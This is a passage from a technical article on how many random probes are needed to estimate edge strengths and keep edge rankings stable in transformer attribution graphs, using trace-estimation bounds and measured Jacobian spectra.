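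2 exp(−c · min(t²/(K⁴ ‖A‖_F²), t/(K² ‖A‖)))

where ‖A‖ is the operator norm, the largest factor by which A can stretch a vector. Small deviations become unlikely as fast as for a normal variable, and large ones more slowly. Rademacher vectors meet the conditions. Averaging over m probes puts a factor of m in the exponent, because the average is one quadratic form in a vector m times as long.

The constant c is unspecified, so the inequality shows how the error scales but doesn't give a number of probes. For that one needs a bound with explicit constants. Roosta-Khorasani and Ascher (2014), in *Improved bounds on sample size for implicit matrix trace estimators*, prove one for positive semidefinite matrices, which are symmetric matrices for which z^T B z is never negative. B = J J^T always qualifies. With Rademacher probes, the relative error is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ if

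m ≥ 6 ln(2/δ)/ε²

The size of the matrix doesn't matter. For Gaussian probes the factor is 8 instead of 6.

Cortinovis and Kressner (2020), in *On randomized trace estimates for indefinite matrices with an application to determinants*, prove the bound m ≥ 8(1 + ε) μ ln(2/δ)/ε², which depends on the matrix B through μ, its largest eigenvalue divided by its trace. The simpler bound is better for a single squared norm, where μ is 1, but theirs is better when the strength is spread across several directions or inputs.

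The next table applies these results to an edge whose strength is a single squared norm, requiring an error of at most 10 percent with 95 percent probability. The normal approximation assumes many positions of similar size. Chebyshev's inequality, which uses only the variance, is included for comparison.

| Method | Probes |
|---|---|
| Normal approximation | about 770 |
| Roosta-Khorasani and Ascher, Rademacher probes | about 2,200 |
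| Roosta-Khorasani and Ascher, Gaussian probes | about 2,950 |
| Cortinovis and Kressner, Rademacher probes | about 3,250 |
| Chebyshev's inequality | 4,000 |

The proven numbers are three to five times what the approximation suggests because they have to hold for every matrix. Roosta-Khorasani and Ascher have another bound that can be much lower. For each row of B, they divide the sum of the squared off-diagonal entries by the square of the diagonal entry. The largest of these ratios, K_H, gives m > 2 K_H ln(2/δ)/ε². In the worked example the three ratios are 0.31, 0.32 and 1.25, so about 920 probes are enough. They warn that this bound is pessimistic when one row has a much larger ratio than the rest, as it does here. The bound helps most when the Jacobian's rows barely overlap.

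The formula in *A Modern Analysis of Hutchinson's Trace Estimator* (Skorski, 2020) gives too few probes, about 440 for the same case, because its proof drops a factor of 2 from the variance. With 440 probes, the estimate of a squared norm spread over many positions has a standard deviation of 6.7 percent, so about 14 percent of estimates, rather than the intended 5 percent, would miss by more than 10 percent.

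For signed edges, Baston and Nakatsukasa prove that m > 2 ln(2/δ)/ε² Rademacher probes keep the error of one diagonal entry below ε times the Euclidean norm of the rest of its row, with probability at least 1 − δ. For the random sum of targets, that norm is the square root of the source's total squared weight on all other targets. The bound holds for any matrix and any ε, whereas their Gaussian version requires ε ≤ 1. If the error is measured relative to the edge itself, the required m is multiplied by (1 − p)/p, where p is the edge's share of its source's total squared weight. For 10 percent error with 95 percent probability, an edge with p = 0.5 needs about 740 probes, and one with p = 0.1 needs about 6,600.

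Projections have a worse guarantee because their matrix B is indefinite, so z^T B z can be positive or negative. Cortinovis and Kressner point out that a relative error bound is unrealistic for such matrices, since the trace can be zero while the error isn't. Their absolute error bound still applies. For the edge with a cosine of 0.05, it takes about 150,000 probes to guarantee an error below 20 percent with 95 percent probability under this bound.

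### A bound on the whole list of edges

Some theorems control the error of all diagonal entries together. Dharangutte and Musco (2022), in *A Tight Analysis of Hutchinson's Diagonal Estimator*, prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖estimate − diagonal‖ ≤ c √(ln(2/δ)/m) · ‖Ā‖_F

where Ā is the matrix with its diagonal set to zero and c is a fixed but unspecified constant. The bound is dimension-free, meaning that the size of the matrix doesn't appear in it. This improves on Baston and Nakatsukasa, whose bound for the whole diagonal contains the logarithm of the matrix size.

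For attribution graphs, however, the error still depends on the number of targets, n, through Ā. In the imagined matrix for the random sum of targets, every row is a copy of the source's list of n edges, so the sum of the squared off-diagonal entries, ‖Ā‖_F², is n − 1 times the sum of the source's squared edge weights. Dharangutte and Musco also show that the expected squared error is exactly ‖Ā‖_F²/m, so the error of the whole list is typically √((n − 1)/m) times the list's Euclidean norm. With 7,500 targets and 100 probes, the noise is almost nine times as large as the signal. Noise and signal become equal at m = n − 1, where exact computation would take only one more pass. This sketch can find a source's few dominant edges, but it can't reproduce the whole list in few passes.

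A good bound on the error of the whole list doesn't guarantee a small error on each edge. Suppose a list has 10,000 edges with a weight of 0.01 each, so that its length is 1, and the error of the whole list is at most 0.1. If the error is spread evenly, every edge is off by 0.001, or 10 percent. But the bound also permits an error of 0.1 on a single edge, which is ten times its weight and could easily reverse its sign. Dharangutte and Musco's example of a tight case also has its error concentrated in one place. Their two-by-two matrix has a 1 in the upper right corner and zeros elsewhere, and all of the error in its diagonal falls on the first diagonal entry.

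Hallman and colleagues distinguish normwise accuracy, which limits the error of every entry to a fraction ε of the largest entry, from componentwise accuracy, which limits it to a fraction ε of the entry itself. With a normwise guarantee at ε = 0.1, the strongest edge is off by at most 10% of its weight, but an edge one hundredth as strong can be off by ten times its own weight.

### A guarantee for a million edges

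A graph has many edges, and a 5 percent chance of failure for each one means many failures. Among a million edge strengths, 50,000 would on average miss by more than 10 percent. The union bound gives a guarantee for all of them at once. The probability that at least one estimate fails is no larger than the sum of the individual probabilities, whether or not the errors are related. To keep this sum at 5 percent, each edge may fail with a probability of only 0.05/1,000,000, or 5 · 10⁻⁸. Roosta-Khorasani and Ascher's bound then gives

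m ≥ 6 · ln(2/(5 · 10⁻⁸))/0.1² = 6 · 17.5/0.01 ≈ 10,500

The number of probes needed depends much more on the tolerated error than on the number of edges. A million edges need less than five times as many probes as one edge, because the requirement grows only logarithmically with the number of edges. Halving the tolerated error from 10 to 5 percent raises the requirement to 42,000 probes, and accepting 50 percent lowers it to about 420. The normal approximation still gives roughly 6,000 probes for a million edges at 10 percent error, so looseness in the proof isn't the main reason the requirement is high.

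For a single input, computing edges exactly usually takes less work than running 10,500 probes. An exact edge strength over 1,024 positions takes about a tenth as many passes per target feature, and a full exact graph with signs takes 7,500 passes. For the image model of Mazur and colleagues, 10,500 probes would take about seven hours, slightly longer than the exact graph.

Signed edges are even harder to estimate. With the random sum of targets, Baston and Nakatsukasa's bound gives 3,500 probes for a million edges, but this only limits each error to 10 percent of the source's weight on its other targets. An edge with a tenth of its source's squared weight would need about 31,500 probes to limit the error to 10 percent of the edge itself.

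Averaging over many inputs can make sketching take less computation than exact calculation. Suppose an edge strength is summed over 500 texts of 1,024 tokens, with new random signs for each text. B then consists of one separate block per text, and if all texts contribute equally, the largest eigenvalue is 1/500 of the trace. Cortinovis and Kressner's bound therefore falls by a factor of 500, from about 15,400 probes per text to 31. This is enough to keep the error of a million edge strengths below 10 percent with 95 percent probability, and it takes about 3 percent of the 1,024 passes per text needed for exact computation. This reduction depends on the texts contributing equally. If a single text supplied all the strength of an edge, the bound would return to 15,400 probes for that text, or 15 times as many passes as exact computation.

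## What do heavy-tailed transformer spectra do to the error bounds?

A heavy-tailed spectrum makes edge strengths noisier, but their typical error never exceeds √(2/m) times the true value. The spectrum is the list of singular values of the Jacobian J, the factors by which J stretches a set of perpendicular directions. In a heavy-tailed spectrum, a few of these values are much larger than the rest. Trained transformers have such spectra, especially across many layers. Signed edges have no comparable limit, and a dominant direction can make many of them far noisier.

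### The participation ratio

Let σ_1, σ_2 and so on be the singular values of J, from largest to smallest. The eigenvalues of B = J J^T are their squares. The edge strength, which is the trace of B, is therefore Σσ_i², and the squared Frobenius norm of B is Σσ_i⁴. With Gaussian probes the estimate has variance 2‖B‖_F²/m, and dividing by the square of the true strength gives

relative variance = 2/(m · PR), where PR = (Σσ_i²)² / Σσ_i⁴

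PR is the participation ratio, which is roughly the number of directions that carry the Jacobian's energy. It equals n when n singular values are equal and the rest are zero. Its minimum is 1, when only one singular value is nonzero, so the relative variance never exceeds 2/m. In the worked example, the participation ratio is 4.25²/9.5625 = 1.9, so one Gaussian probe has a relative standard deviation of 103 percent.

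A Gaussian probe returns Σσ_i² g_i², where the g_i are independent standard normal variables. Each term is a noisy measurement of one direction's contribution, σ_i². If many directions contribute about equally, their errors largely cancel within a single probe. If one direction dominates, the errors from the others are too small to offset its error, so only more probes improve the estimate.

For Rademacher probes, 2/(m · PR) is an upper limit on the error. The error can be much lower if the dominant output direction lies mostly along one coordinate of the residual stream, because B's largest entry is then on the diagonal.

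The next table shows the effect for power-law spectra, σ_k = k^(−a), with 4,096 directions. The last column gives the number of probes that guarantees an error below 10 percent with 95 percent probability, taking the smaller of the results from the Cortinovis and Kressner bound and the Roosta-Khorasani and Ascher bound.

| Exponent a | Participation ratio | Standard deviation of one Gaussian probe | Gaussian probes for a 10 percent standard deviation | Rademacher probes for the guarantee |
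|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,096 | 2.2 percent | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1,800 | 3.3 percent | 1 | 26 |
| 0.5 | 48 | 20 percent | 5 | 365 |
| 0.75 | 5.5 | 60 percent | 37 | 1,258 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 89 percent | 81 | 1,974 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 131 percent | 172 | 2,214 |

Most of the change in participation ratio happens between exponents of 0.25 and 1. At 0.5, doubling the width from 4,096 to 8,192 raises the ratio only from 48 to 56. Above 0.5, a wider model hardly raises it, because the sums converge. With an exponent of 1, even an infinitely wide residual stream would have a participation ratio of 2.5.

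The last two columns level off at 200 and about 2,200 probes because both guarantees hold for every spectrum. Roosta-Khorasani and Ascher's main improvement was to remove the rank of the matrix from an earlier version of their bound.

The strength of an edge between two single features is a squared norm, so its participation ratio is 1 for any Jacobian. A flat spectrum helps only with edges between whole blocks of activations.

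Averaging over texts restores some of the lost accuracy. If N texts contribute equally and each have participation ratio r, the combined ratio is N · r. With 500 texts and the ratio of 2.5 from the table, one probe per text gives a standard deviation of 4 percent.

### Measured spectra

The most complete measurements come from Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*. They computed exact Jacobians of every transformer block in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B on 1,000 text samples, then multiplied the blocks' Jacobians together to get the Jacobian across many layers. They summarize each spectrum across layers by its effective rank,

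effective rank = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i), with p_i = σ_i²/Σσ_j²

Here p_i is the share of the energy in direction i. The participation ratio is 1/Σp_i², which is never larger than the effective rank and can be much smaller. If one direction has half the energy and 1,000 others share the rest equally, the effective rank is 63 and the participation ratio is 4. A measured effective rank therefore gives only a minimum number of Gaussian probes. For a standard deviation of 10 percent, that minimum is 200 divided by the effective rank, and the number actually needed lies between the minimum and 200.

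| Jacobian | Effective rank | Minimum Gaussian probes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, last layer | 436 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, all 32 layers | 6.7 | 30 |
| Gemma 4 E4B, all 42 layers | 5.9 | 34 |
| OLMo 3 7B, all 32 layers | 42 | 5 |
| OLMo 3 7B before training, all 32 layers | 326 | 1 |

Sketching still takes far less computation than the exact calculation. Computing the squared norm of Llama's full Jacobian exactly takes 4,096 backward passes, one per row, while estimating it with a 10 percent standard deviation takes 30 to 200 probes.

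Fernando and Guitchounts also report participation ratios directly for single blocks, which range from 9 to 1,860. The most concentrated block would therefore need 23 Gaussian probes and the least concentrated would need 1. The loss of averaging is mostly a problem for edges that span many layers.

Training causes most of this concentration, as the two OLMo rows show. Tests of sketching on randomly initialized transformers would therefore be too optimistic. Depth alone can also concentrate a spectrum. *Why Deep Jacobian Spectra Separate* (2026) proves that in piecewise-linear networks at initialization, the leading singular values grow or shrink exponentially with depth, each at its own rate. If the two largest rates differed by 0.1 per layer, the first singular value would be about 25 times the second after 32 layers, and the participation ratio would be close to 1. But the theory models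 the Jacobian as a product of masked weight matrices, without residual connections, and untrained OLMo has an effective rank of 326.

Fernando and Guitchounts ran each block on only one token, so their Jacobians omit influence between positions. They also kept only the 512 largest singular values for Llama. The cutoff should matter little across all layers, where a few directions dominate, but the last layer's effective rank of 436 is so close to 512 that the full spectrum may well have a higher one.

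Attribution graphs use a different Jacobian, with frozen attention patterns and no derivatives through the MLPs. The closest measurements are of "detached" Jacobians, which freeze each nonlinearity at its value on the prompt but keep the MLPs' contribution. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) finds extremely low rank in such Jacobians for Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, all on the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the". Fernando and Guitchounts cite a stable rank of about 1 to 3 for detached Jacobians of Llama 3.2 3B. The stable rank of J is Σσ_i²/σ_1², and the participation ratio lies between this number and its square. The participation ratio here is therefore between 1 and 9, so a 10 percent standard deviation requires 23 to 200 Gaussian probes. Removing the MLPs could make the spectrum flatter, since the unchanged residual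 stream would then make up more of the Jacobian, but these measurements don't test that.

Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) measure influence between positions in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*. The Jacobian lens averages Jacobians over many contexts to find directions with a consistent effect on the output. To compare the average with its parts, they computed exact Jacobians from one token at the middle block to the next token at the last block, in four models from Gemma-2-2B to Qwen3-14B. They used 96 prompts, including Wikipedia articles in six languages, code, poems and recipes, which gave 768 matrices per model. Because the input and output are at different tokens, no residual connection links them directly, and all influence passes through attention.

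Ostrow and colleagues fit power laws to the resulting spectra. How well such a fit predicts the sketching error depends on the exponent, a. If a is 1, the first 100 singular values give a participation ratio of 2.47, almost the 2.50 of the full spectrum. If a is 0.5, they give 16, compared with 48 for the full spectrum, so most of the ratio comes from smaller singular values, where a fit is less certain.

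A single power law may also be the wrong shape. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) fitted five families of curves to the spectra of information metrics in language models, which are a different kind of matrix from Jacobians. One global power law was the best fit by a standard model-selection criterion in under 7 percent of the combinations of model and context, and every spectrum had a crossover between a core and a steeper or shallower tail. If Jacobians behave similarly, the table of exponents gives a rough idea of the size of the effect but can't be used to calculate it for a given model.

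An averaged Jacobian can have a very different spectrum from the matrices being averaged. Ostrow and colleagues construct matrices that all have the singular values e^(−βj) but assign them to shared directions in a random order. The average of many such matrices has a flat spectrum. With β = 0.5, each matrix has a participation ratio of about 2.2, while the ratio of the average approaches the full number of dimensions. A sketch of a single prompt multiplies that prompt's own Jacobian, so spectra of averaged Jacobians can make the sketch look much more accurate than it is.

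A researcher can also estimate the participation ratio from the probes already used for the sketch:

1. Keep the backward products z_1^T J to z_m^T J.
2. Take the dot product of each pair of different products and square it.
3. Average these squares, which gives an unbiased estimate of Σσ_i⁴.
4. Divide the square of the estimated edge strength by this average.

This works because the dot product of two backward products is z_i^T B z_j, and for independent probes its square averages to ‖B‖_F². The calculation needs no further passes through the model. The estimate of the ratio is noisy with few probes, but it should be accurate enough to tell a ratio of 3 from one of 300.

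### Guarantees that survive and guarantees that fail

A few dominant directions affect the various error bounds very differently:

| Bound or estimate | With a few dominant directions |
|---|---|
| Standard deviation of an edge strength at most √(2/m) | Still holds |
| Proven bound of 6 ln(2/δ)/ε² Rademacher probes for an edge strength | Still holds |
| Smaller error from averaging over directions | Mostly disappears |
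| Normal approximation for rare, large errors | Fails when there are few probes |
| Relative error of a signed sum | Has no limit for any spectrum |
| Signed edges from random projections | Become noisier for features outside the dominant directions |
| Probes made by multiplying k independent sign vectors | The variance limit grows up to about 3^k |

Some published bounds get worse at low stable rank even though the estimator doesn't. For a single Rademacher probe of a symmetric matrix A, Han and colleagues bound the probability of an error above ε‖A‖_F by (√2 + 2/√s)²/ε², where s = ‖A‖_F²/‖A‖² is the stable rank. This is close to 2/ε² when s is large but 11.7/ε² when s is 1. The variance of one probe is at most 2‖A‖_F² for every symmetric matrix, so Chebyshev's inequality gives 2/ε² for any s. The extra factor therefore comes from the proof. It shrinks with more probes, because averaging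 m probes replaces s with ms in the formula. With 100 probes and s = 1, the numerator is 2.6 instead of 2.

### Rare large errors

Dominant directions do change how often very large errors occur. Ignoring constants, the exponent in the Hanson-Wright inequality grows quadratically with the error up to √(m · s/2) standard deviations and linearly beyond that, where s is now the stable rank of B. *Improved variants of the Hutch++ algorithm for trace estimation* (2021) gives a version with explicit constants for Gaussian probes. For one choice of its free parameter, linear growth begins at 0.77 times this threshold.

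If one direction dominates, s is 1, and with 10 probes the change comes at about two standard deviations. The estimate is then the true strength times the average of 10 squared normal variables, so its exact distribution is known. It exceeds three times the true strength with a probability of about 1 in 1,170, compared with 1 in 258,000 under the normal approximation. Among a million such edges, about 860 rather than 4 would be estimated at more than three times their true strength. Many of these could wrongly enter a circuit if the threshold were a few times the typical edge strength.

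Rare large errors stop being a problem with more probes. At the earlier estimate of about 6,000 probes for a million edges at 10 percent error, the bound changes form at roughly 55 standard deviations, far beyond any error that would matter. *Hutch++* (2020), which introduces a trace estimator that needs fewer probes, proves that the quadratic part of the bound is enough once the number of probes exceeds a constant times ln(1/δ). Rare large errors therefore matter mainly when someone screens a very large number of edges with a handful of probes.

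### Signed sums that cancel

The √(2/m) limit doesn't apply to signed sums, because positive and negative eigenvalues cancel in the trace but their squares still add in the variance.

*Stochastic trace estimation for positive trace-class operators* (2026) states a bound for any symmetric matrix A that shows the difference. With Gaussian probes, the absolute error is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ if

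m ≥ (4/ε²)(‖A‖_F² + ε‖A‖) ln(2/δ)

If A has 199 nonzero eigenvalues, all equal to 1, its trace is 199, and 9 probes are enough to estimate the trace to within 10 percent with 95 percent probability. If 99 of those eigenvalues are −1 instead, the trace is 1, and the same relative accuracy takes about 294,000 probes. The Frobenius norm and the singular values are the same in both cases, so they can't be used to distinguish them.

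Unless the two compressed vectors are parallel, the matrix for a signed edge from random projections has two nonzero eigenvalues, one positive and one negative, which at least partly cancel. In the worked example, the eigenvalues are 7.5 and −10.5, which sum to the edge of −3.

### Dominant directions and dominant sources

A heavy-tailed Jacobian makes this cancellation worse for most features. The error of a projected edge depends on the cosine between the source's decoder vector and the backpropagated encoder vector J^T e_t. If J has a dominant direction, J^T e_t is likely to point mostly along it, even if e_t has only a small component there.

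Suppose that one singular value is 100 and all others are 1, and that the unit vector e_t has a component of 0.1 along the dominant output direction. The backpropagated vector then has a component of 10 along the dominant input direction and a length of about 1 in all other directions. A source with no component along the dominant direction might have a cosine of 0.5 with the rest of the vector, but its cosine with the whole vector is only about 0.05. Estimating its edge weight to within 20 percent would take about 125 probes without the dominant direction and about 10,000 with it, even though the edge weight is the same in both cases. Computing the dominant direction exactly, as deflation does, would remove this noise.

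A dominant source has a similar effect if the projection sketch starts random vectors at all source points in the same pass. The first token is probably such a source, since *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* finds that it has the largest singular values on every model tested. If the backpropagated vector at the first token is 20 times as long as the one at another position, it contributes 400 times as much squared length to the noise. An edge from that other position could then need hundreds of times as many probes as it would in a separate pass.

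The simplest fix is to run separate passes for the first token, or to leave it out if its edges aren't of interest. Ostrow and colleagues skip the first 16 tokens when they fit their lens because these tokens have unusual activations that attract attention from many later positions.

The random sum of targets doesn't have this problem, because each edge gets noise only from the same source's other edges. But a target that responds strongly to every source can hide weaker edges throughout the graph.

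### Multiplying independent probes

Some sketches use a product of random signs where an ordinary sketch would use one. For example, to mix features and token positions, one could draw a random sign φ_s for each position and ψ_i for each feature, and give feature i at position s the sign φ_s ψ_i. The estimate is still unbiased, but the signs of different pairs are no longer independent.

Meyer and Avron (2025) analysed such probes in *Hutchinson's Estimator is Bad at Kronecker-Trace-Estimation*. The Kronecker product of k sign vectors contains every product that takes one entry from each vector. They prove that if each vector has d entries, the variance of one probe is at most (3 − 2/d)^k times the squared trace for any matrix without negative eigenvalues. They also prove that some matrices need on the order of (3 − 2/d)^k/ε² probes for a relative standard deviation of ε, so exponential growth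 in k is unavoidable in the worst case.

For long vectors, the worst-case relative variance of one probe is 3^k − 1. Reducing the relative standard deviation to 10 percent then takes 200 probes for k = 1, 800 for k = 2, 2,600 for k = 3 and 5.9 million for k = 10. Oktay and colleagues saw similar growth when they inserted a random matrix at every layer, although they estimated signed gradients rather than a trace.

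The worst case is a matrix that is itself a Kronecker product, and transformers contain such matrices. A frozen attention head multiplies an attention pattern over positions with a fixed weight matrix over residual dimensions, and Elhage and colleagues write it as exactly this kind of product. If the two factors have participation ratios r_1 and r_2, Gaussian probes give these relative variances for one probe:

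- independent entries for all pairs: 2/(r_1 r_2)
- products of two independent vectors: (1 + 2/r_1)(1 + 2/r_2) − 1

If nearly all tokens attend to the first one, so that r_1 is 1, and r_2 is 50, the first formula gives 0.04 and the second gives 2.12, so multiplying the vectors requires 53 times as many probes. It only avoids generating more random numbers, which takes almost no time compared with a backward pass. When sketching over features and positions, it is therefore better to draw a separate sign for every feature-position pair.

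Some matrices need fewer probes. Meyer and Avron show that for a random rank-one matrix, 2/ε² Rademacher probes are enough on average, however many vectors go into the product. But a Jacobian in which the same feature interactions repeat at many positions is closer to a Kronecker product than to a random matrix.

Multiplied signs could have contributed to Bushnaq and colleagues' failure to sketch the feature index in the Local Interaction Basis, but they probably weren't the main cause. This is conjecture, and it assumes that they multiplied the signs when they used separate ones for features and positions. In that case k would be only 2, which limits the error. With 768 probes, matching the width of GPT-2 small's residual stream, the worst-case error of a trace is √(8/768), or 10 percent, compared with 5 percent for independent signs. An error of 10 percent is probably too small to explain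 the failure by itself.

A more likely cause, though also conjecture, is that they needed a matrix's eigenvectors rather than its trace. For a direction chosen in advance, 768 probes estimate the importance to within about 5 percent. But an eigendecomposition searches all directions, including those where the estimate is most wrong. By the Marchenko-Pastur law, with as many random probes as features on a single input, the estimate can be anywhere from almost 0 to about 4 times a direction's true importance. An estimate near 0 would make the algorithm discard a direction that matters. Drawing new random signs for each text should reduce this error, but whether 500 texts would have been enough depends on how much their Jacobians have in common.

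## How many probes keep the ranking of edges stable?

A few dozen probes can keep most of the strongest edges in a circuit, but no practical number of probes will put a long list of edges in exactly the right order. A ranking depends on the gap between edges as well as the error on each one. A 10 percent error won't reorder two edges if one is three times as strong as the other, but it can easily swap two edges that differ by 2 percent.

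### The chance that two edges swap

Take two edge strengths and let g be the difference between them divided by their average. Suppose that both estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with the largest relative standard deviation an edge strength can have, r = √(2/m). The difference between the estimates then has a standard deviation of about r√2 times the average strength. Zuk, Ein-Dor and Domany (2012), in *Ranking Under Uncertainty*, derive the probability that two noisy scores keep their order. Applied to edge strengths, their formula gives

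swap probability = Φ(−g/(r√2)) = Φ(−g√m/2)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. For a 5 percent chance of a swap, g√m/2 must be 1.645, so m = 10.8/g².

| Gap between the edges | Probes for a 5 percent swap chance | Probes for a 1 percent swap chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 4,330 | 8,660 |
| 10 percent | 1,080 | 2,160 |
| 20 percent | 270 | 540 |
| 50 percent | 43 | 87 |

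If two edges into the same feature differ by less than about 10 percent, then with 1,024 token positions, computing both exactly takes fewer passes than using probes to tell which is larger.

### The order of a whole list

Neighbouring edges in a long list are much closer in strength than that. If the edge at rank k has strength k^(−b), where a larger b means a steeper fall, neighbours differ by a fraction of about b/k. At rank 1,000 with b = 1, the gap is 0.1 percent, and reducing the chance of swapping two neighbours to 5 percent would take about 11 million probes.

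The top few edges are further apart. In *Modeling the variability of rankings*, Hall and Miller (2010) study how far down a noisy ranking the order stays exactly right. On a logarithmic scale, relative errors become additive and a power law becomes an exponential distribution, which is one of the cases they solve. In that case, the number of correctly ordered items grows only as the fourth root of the number of observations, however many items there are. Probes correspond to observations here, so doubling the number of correctly ordered edges takes 16 times as many probes.

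In their simulations, with noise equal to that of about 82 probes at b = 1, the top three of 125 items came out in exactly the right order in 59 percent of runs. With the noise of about 1,600 probes, the top ten of 50,000 did so in 33 percent. Researchers should therefore not read much into the order of a feature's ten strongest inputs.

### Membership in the top K

A circuit made by keeping the K strongest edges only needs the right members. The expected number of wrong ones follows in three steps:

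1. An edge at rank k, above the cutoff, is (K/k)^b times as strong as the edge at rank K. On a logarithmic scale, its margin is b · ln(K/k).
2. It drops out if its error is more negative than this margin, which has a probability of Φ(−b · ln(K/k)/r).
3. Near the cutoff, a small step of size u in ln k contains about K · u edges. Adding up the probabilities gives K · (r/b)/√(2π) edges that drop out, and as many weaker ones take their places.

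The share of the top K that is wrong is therefore

replaced share ≈ 0.4 · r/b

For example, suppose K is 1,000, b is 1 and m is 26, which makes r about 28 percent. The edge at rank 950 then has a 43 percent chance of dropping out, compared with 21 percent for the edge at rank 800 and 0.6 percent for the edge at rank 500. About 111 of the 1,000 edges change.

Neither K nor the total number of edges appears in the formula. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) scores up to 500,000 potential edges per example. If b were the same at both cutoffs, sketching would replace the same share of the top 500 edges as of the top 5,000.

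If sketching replaces a share f of the top K edges, the Jaccard index between the sketched and exact top K is (1 − f)/(1 + f). The index is 0.8 when one edge in nine is replaced. Reaching that level takes about 26/b² probes, which is 26 at b = 1 and 103 at b = 0.5. The next table gives the index for other cases.

| Probes | b = 0.5 | b = 1 | b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| 26 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
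| 100 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

Two sketched runs with different probes agree less with each other than each does with the exact list, because both contain errors. The replaced share is √2 times as large between runs, so reaching an index of 0.8 takes twice as many probes as it does against the exact list (52 at b = 1 and 206 at b = 0.5). Comparing two runs is therefore a way to measure stability without the exact graph. If their index is 0.8, each run's index with the exact list should be about 0.85, and averaging their estimates should raise it to 0.89.

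The formula assumes a power law near the cutoff and independent, normal errors of equal relative size. The normality assumption has little effect. For squared norms spread over many positions and b = 1, the exact replaced share is (m/2)^(m/2) · e^(−m/2)/Γ(m/2 + 1), where Γ is the gamma function. With 10 probes, the exact share is 17.5 percent and the approximation gives 17.8 percent. With one probe, the figures are 48 and 56 percent. Unequal errors have a larger effect, but r is at most √(2/m), so edges whose strength comes from only a few positions make the list more stable than the formula predicts.

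The result is also an average over many runs. With K = 100 and 26 probes, about 11 edges change, give or take 2. Zuk and colleagues prove that the overlap converges to a fixed value as the list grows.

Most of the edges that change are close to the cutoff, so replacing them lowers the list's total strength only slightly. In the example with K = 1,000, replacing 11 percent of the edges lowers it by about 0.5 percent.

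### Slopes from published edge counts

The number of probes needed depends on b, and published edge counts give a rough estimate of b. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted circuits from five Pythia language models for a task in which the model has to copy a token from earlier in the prompt. They used ACDC, which removes edges whose effect on the output is below a threshold. For each model, they report the number of edges left at three thresholds, each about 2.5 times the one before. If the effects follow a power law, we can calculate b from how the number of edges changes with the threshold.

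| Model | Edges from lowest to highest threshold | Estimated b | Probes for an index of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 590, 436, 295 | 2.7 | 4 |
| Pythia-160m | 2,138, 1,396, 904 | 2.1 | 6 |
| Pythia-410m | 5,949, 3,444, 2,073 | 1.7 | 9 |
| Pythia-1b | 1,425, 939, 551 | 1.9 | 7 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 3,770, 2,097, 1,197 | 1.6 | 10 |

A power law fits three of the models well, since the lower and upper pairs of thresholds give values of b within about 0.15 of each other. For Pythia-70m and Pythia-1b, the two values differ by 0.5 to 0.7. All five slopes are steep enough that about ten probes would be sufficient.

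This is only a proxy, because ACDC removes edges one at a time and each removal can change the effect of the next. The effects it measures are also not squared Jacobian norms. If they behave more like unsquared weights, the squared strengths would fall twice as steeply, and ranking them would take even fewer probes. The slope is lower in the larger models, apart from Pythia-1b, so it could be even lower in models with more than 1.4 billion parameters.

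The slope can also differ within one model. In the image model of Mazur and colleagues, a small subset of the image features has most of the influence, while influence is spread more evenly over the text features. The same number of probes would therefore probably give a more stable list of image edges than of text edges.

### Flat regions at the cutoff

If many edges at the cutoff are equally strong, b is close to zero there and more probes barely help. Suppose 100 strong edges are followed by 200 weaker edges of equal strength, and K is 200. Each run then picks the 100 strong edges and a random half of the weaker ones. Two runs share 150 edges on average, which gives a Jaccard index of 0.6 with any number of probes.

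Research on noisy networks has found the same pattern. *Understanding Stability of Noisy Networks through Centrality Measures and Local Connections* (2016) reports that the highest-ranked nodes fall into groups, and that the top k are stable only if the cutoff does not fall inside a group. *Consistent Identification of Top-K Nodes in Noisy Networks* (2026) gives conditions under which recovering the top k is provably impossible. For edges, the simplest fix is to move the cutoff to where the strengths fall steeply. In the example, setting K to 100 or 300 would remove the problem.

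A rank correlation over all edges can hide such instability. Zuk and colleagues found that, with normally distributed scores, noise reduces the overlap between the measured and true top K much more than it reduces the share of pairs in the right order. They applied their method to cancer studies that rank genes by how well each gene predicts survival. A study would need around 1,000 patients for its top 1 percent of genes to overlap with the true list by about half, but the studies had a few hundred at most.

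### Shared probes

So far the errors of different edges have been independent, but in practice one backward pass estimates many edges with the same random signs. This makes their errors correlated. Kolpaczki, Nielen and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Antithetic Sampling for Top-k Shapley Identification*, study the same issue for Shapley values, which divide a model's prediction among its input features. They show that finding the top k depends on the variance of differences,

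Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2 Cov(X, Y)

so a positive covariance helps and a negative one hurts.

Using the same probes for both edges can make their ranking more or less reliable, even with only two token positions. Suppose edge A has attributions of 2 and 1, so its strength (the sum of their squares) is 5, and edge B has attributions of 1 and 1, so its strength is 2. The probe (1, 1) gives estimates of 9 for A and 4 for B, and the probe (1, −1) gives 1 and 0, so shared probes always rank A first. With separate probes, A gets 1 while B gets 4 a quarter of the time, which reverses the order. If B's attributions are instead 1 and −1, its strength is still 2, but the shared probes give 9 and 0 or 1 and 4. The order is then wrong half the time with shared probes and a quarter of the time with separate ones.

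With many positions, the correlation between the two errors is approximately c², where c is the cosine between the two edges' lists of attributions. Sharing therefore reduces the number of probes needed to separate the edges to about 1 − c² times what it would otherwise be. If c is 0.95, separating two edges with a 10 percent gap takes about 105 probes instead of 1,080. If the lists are unrelated, sharing makes almost no difference.

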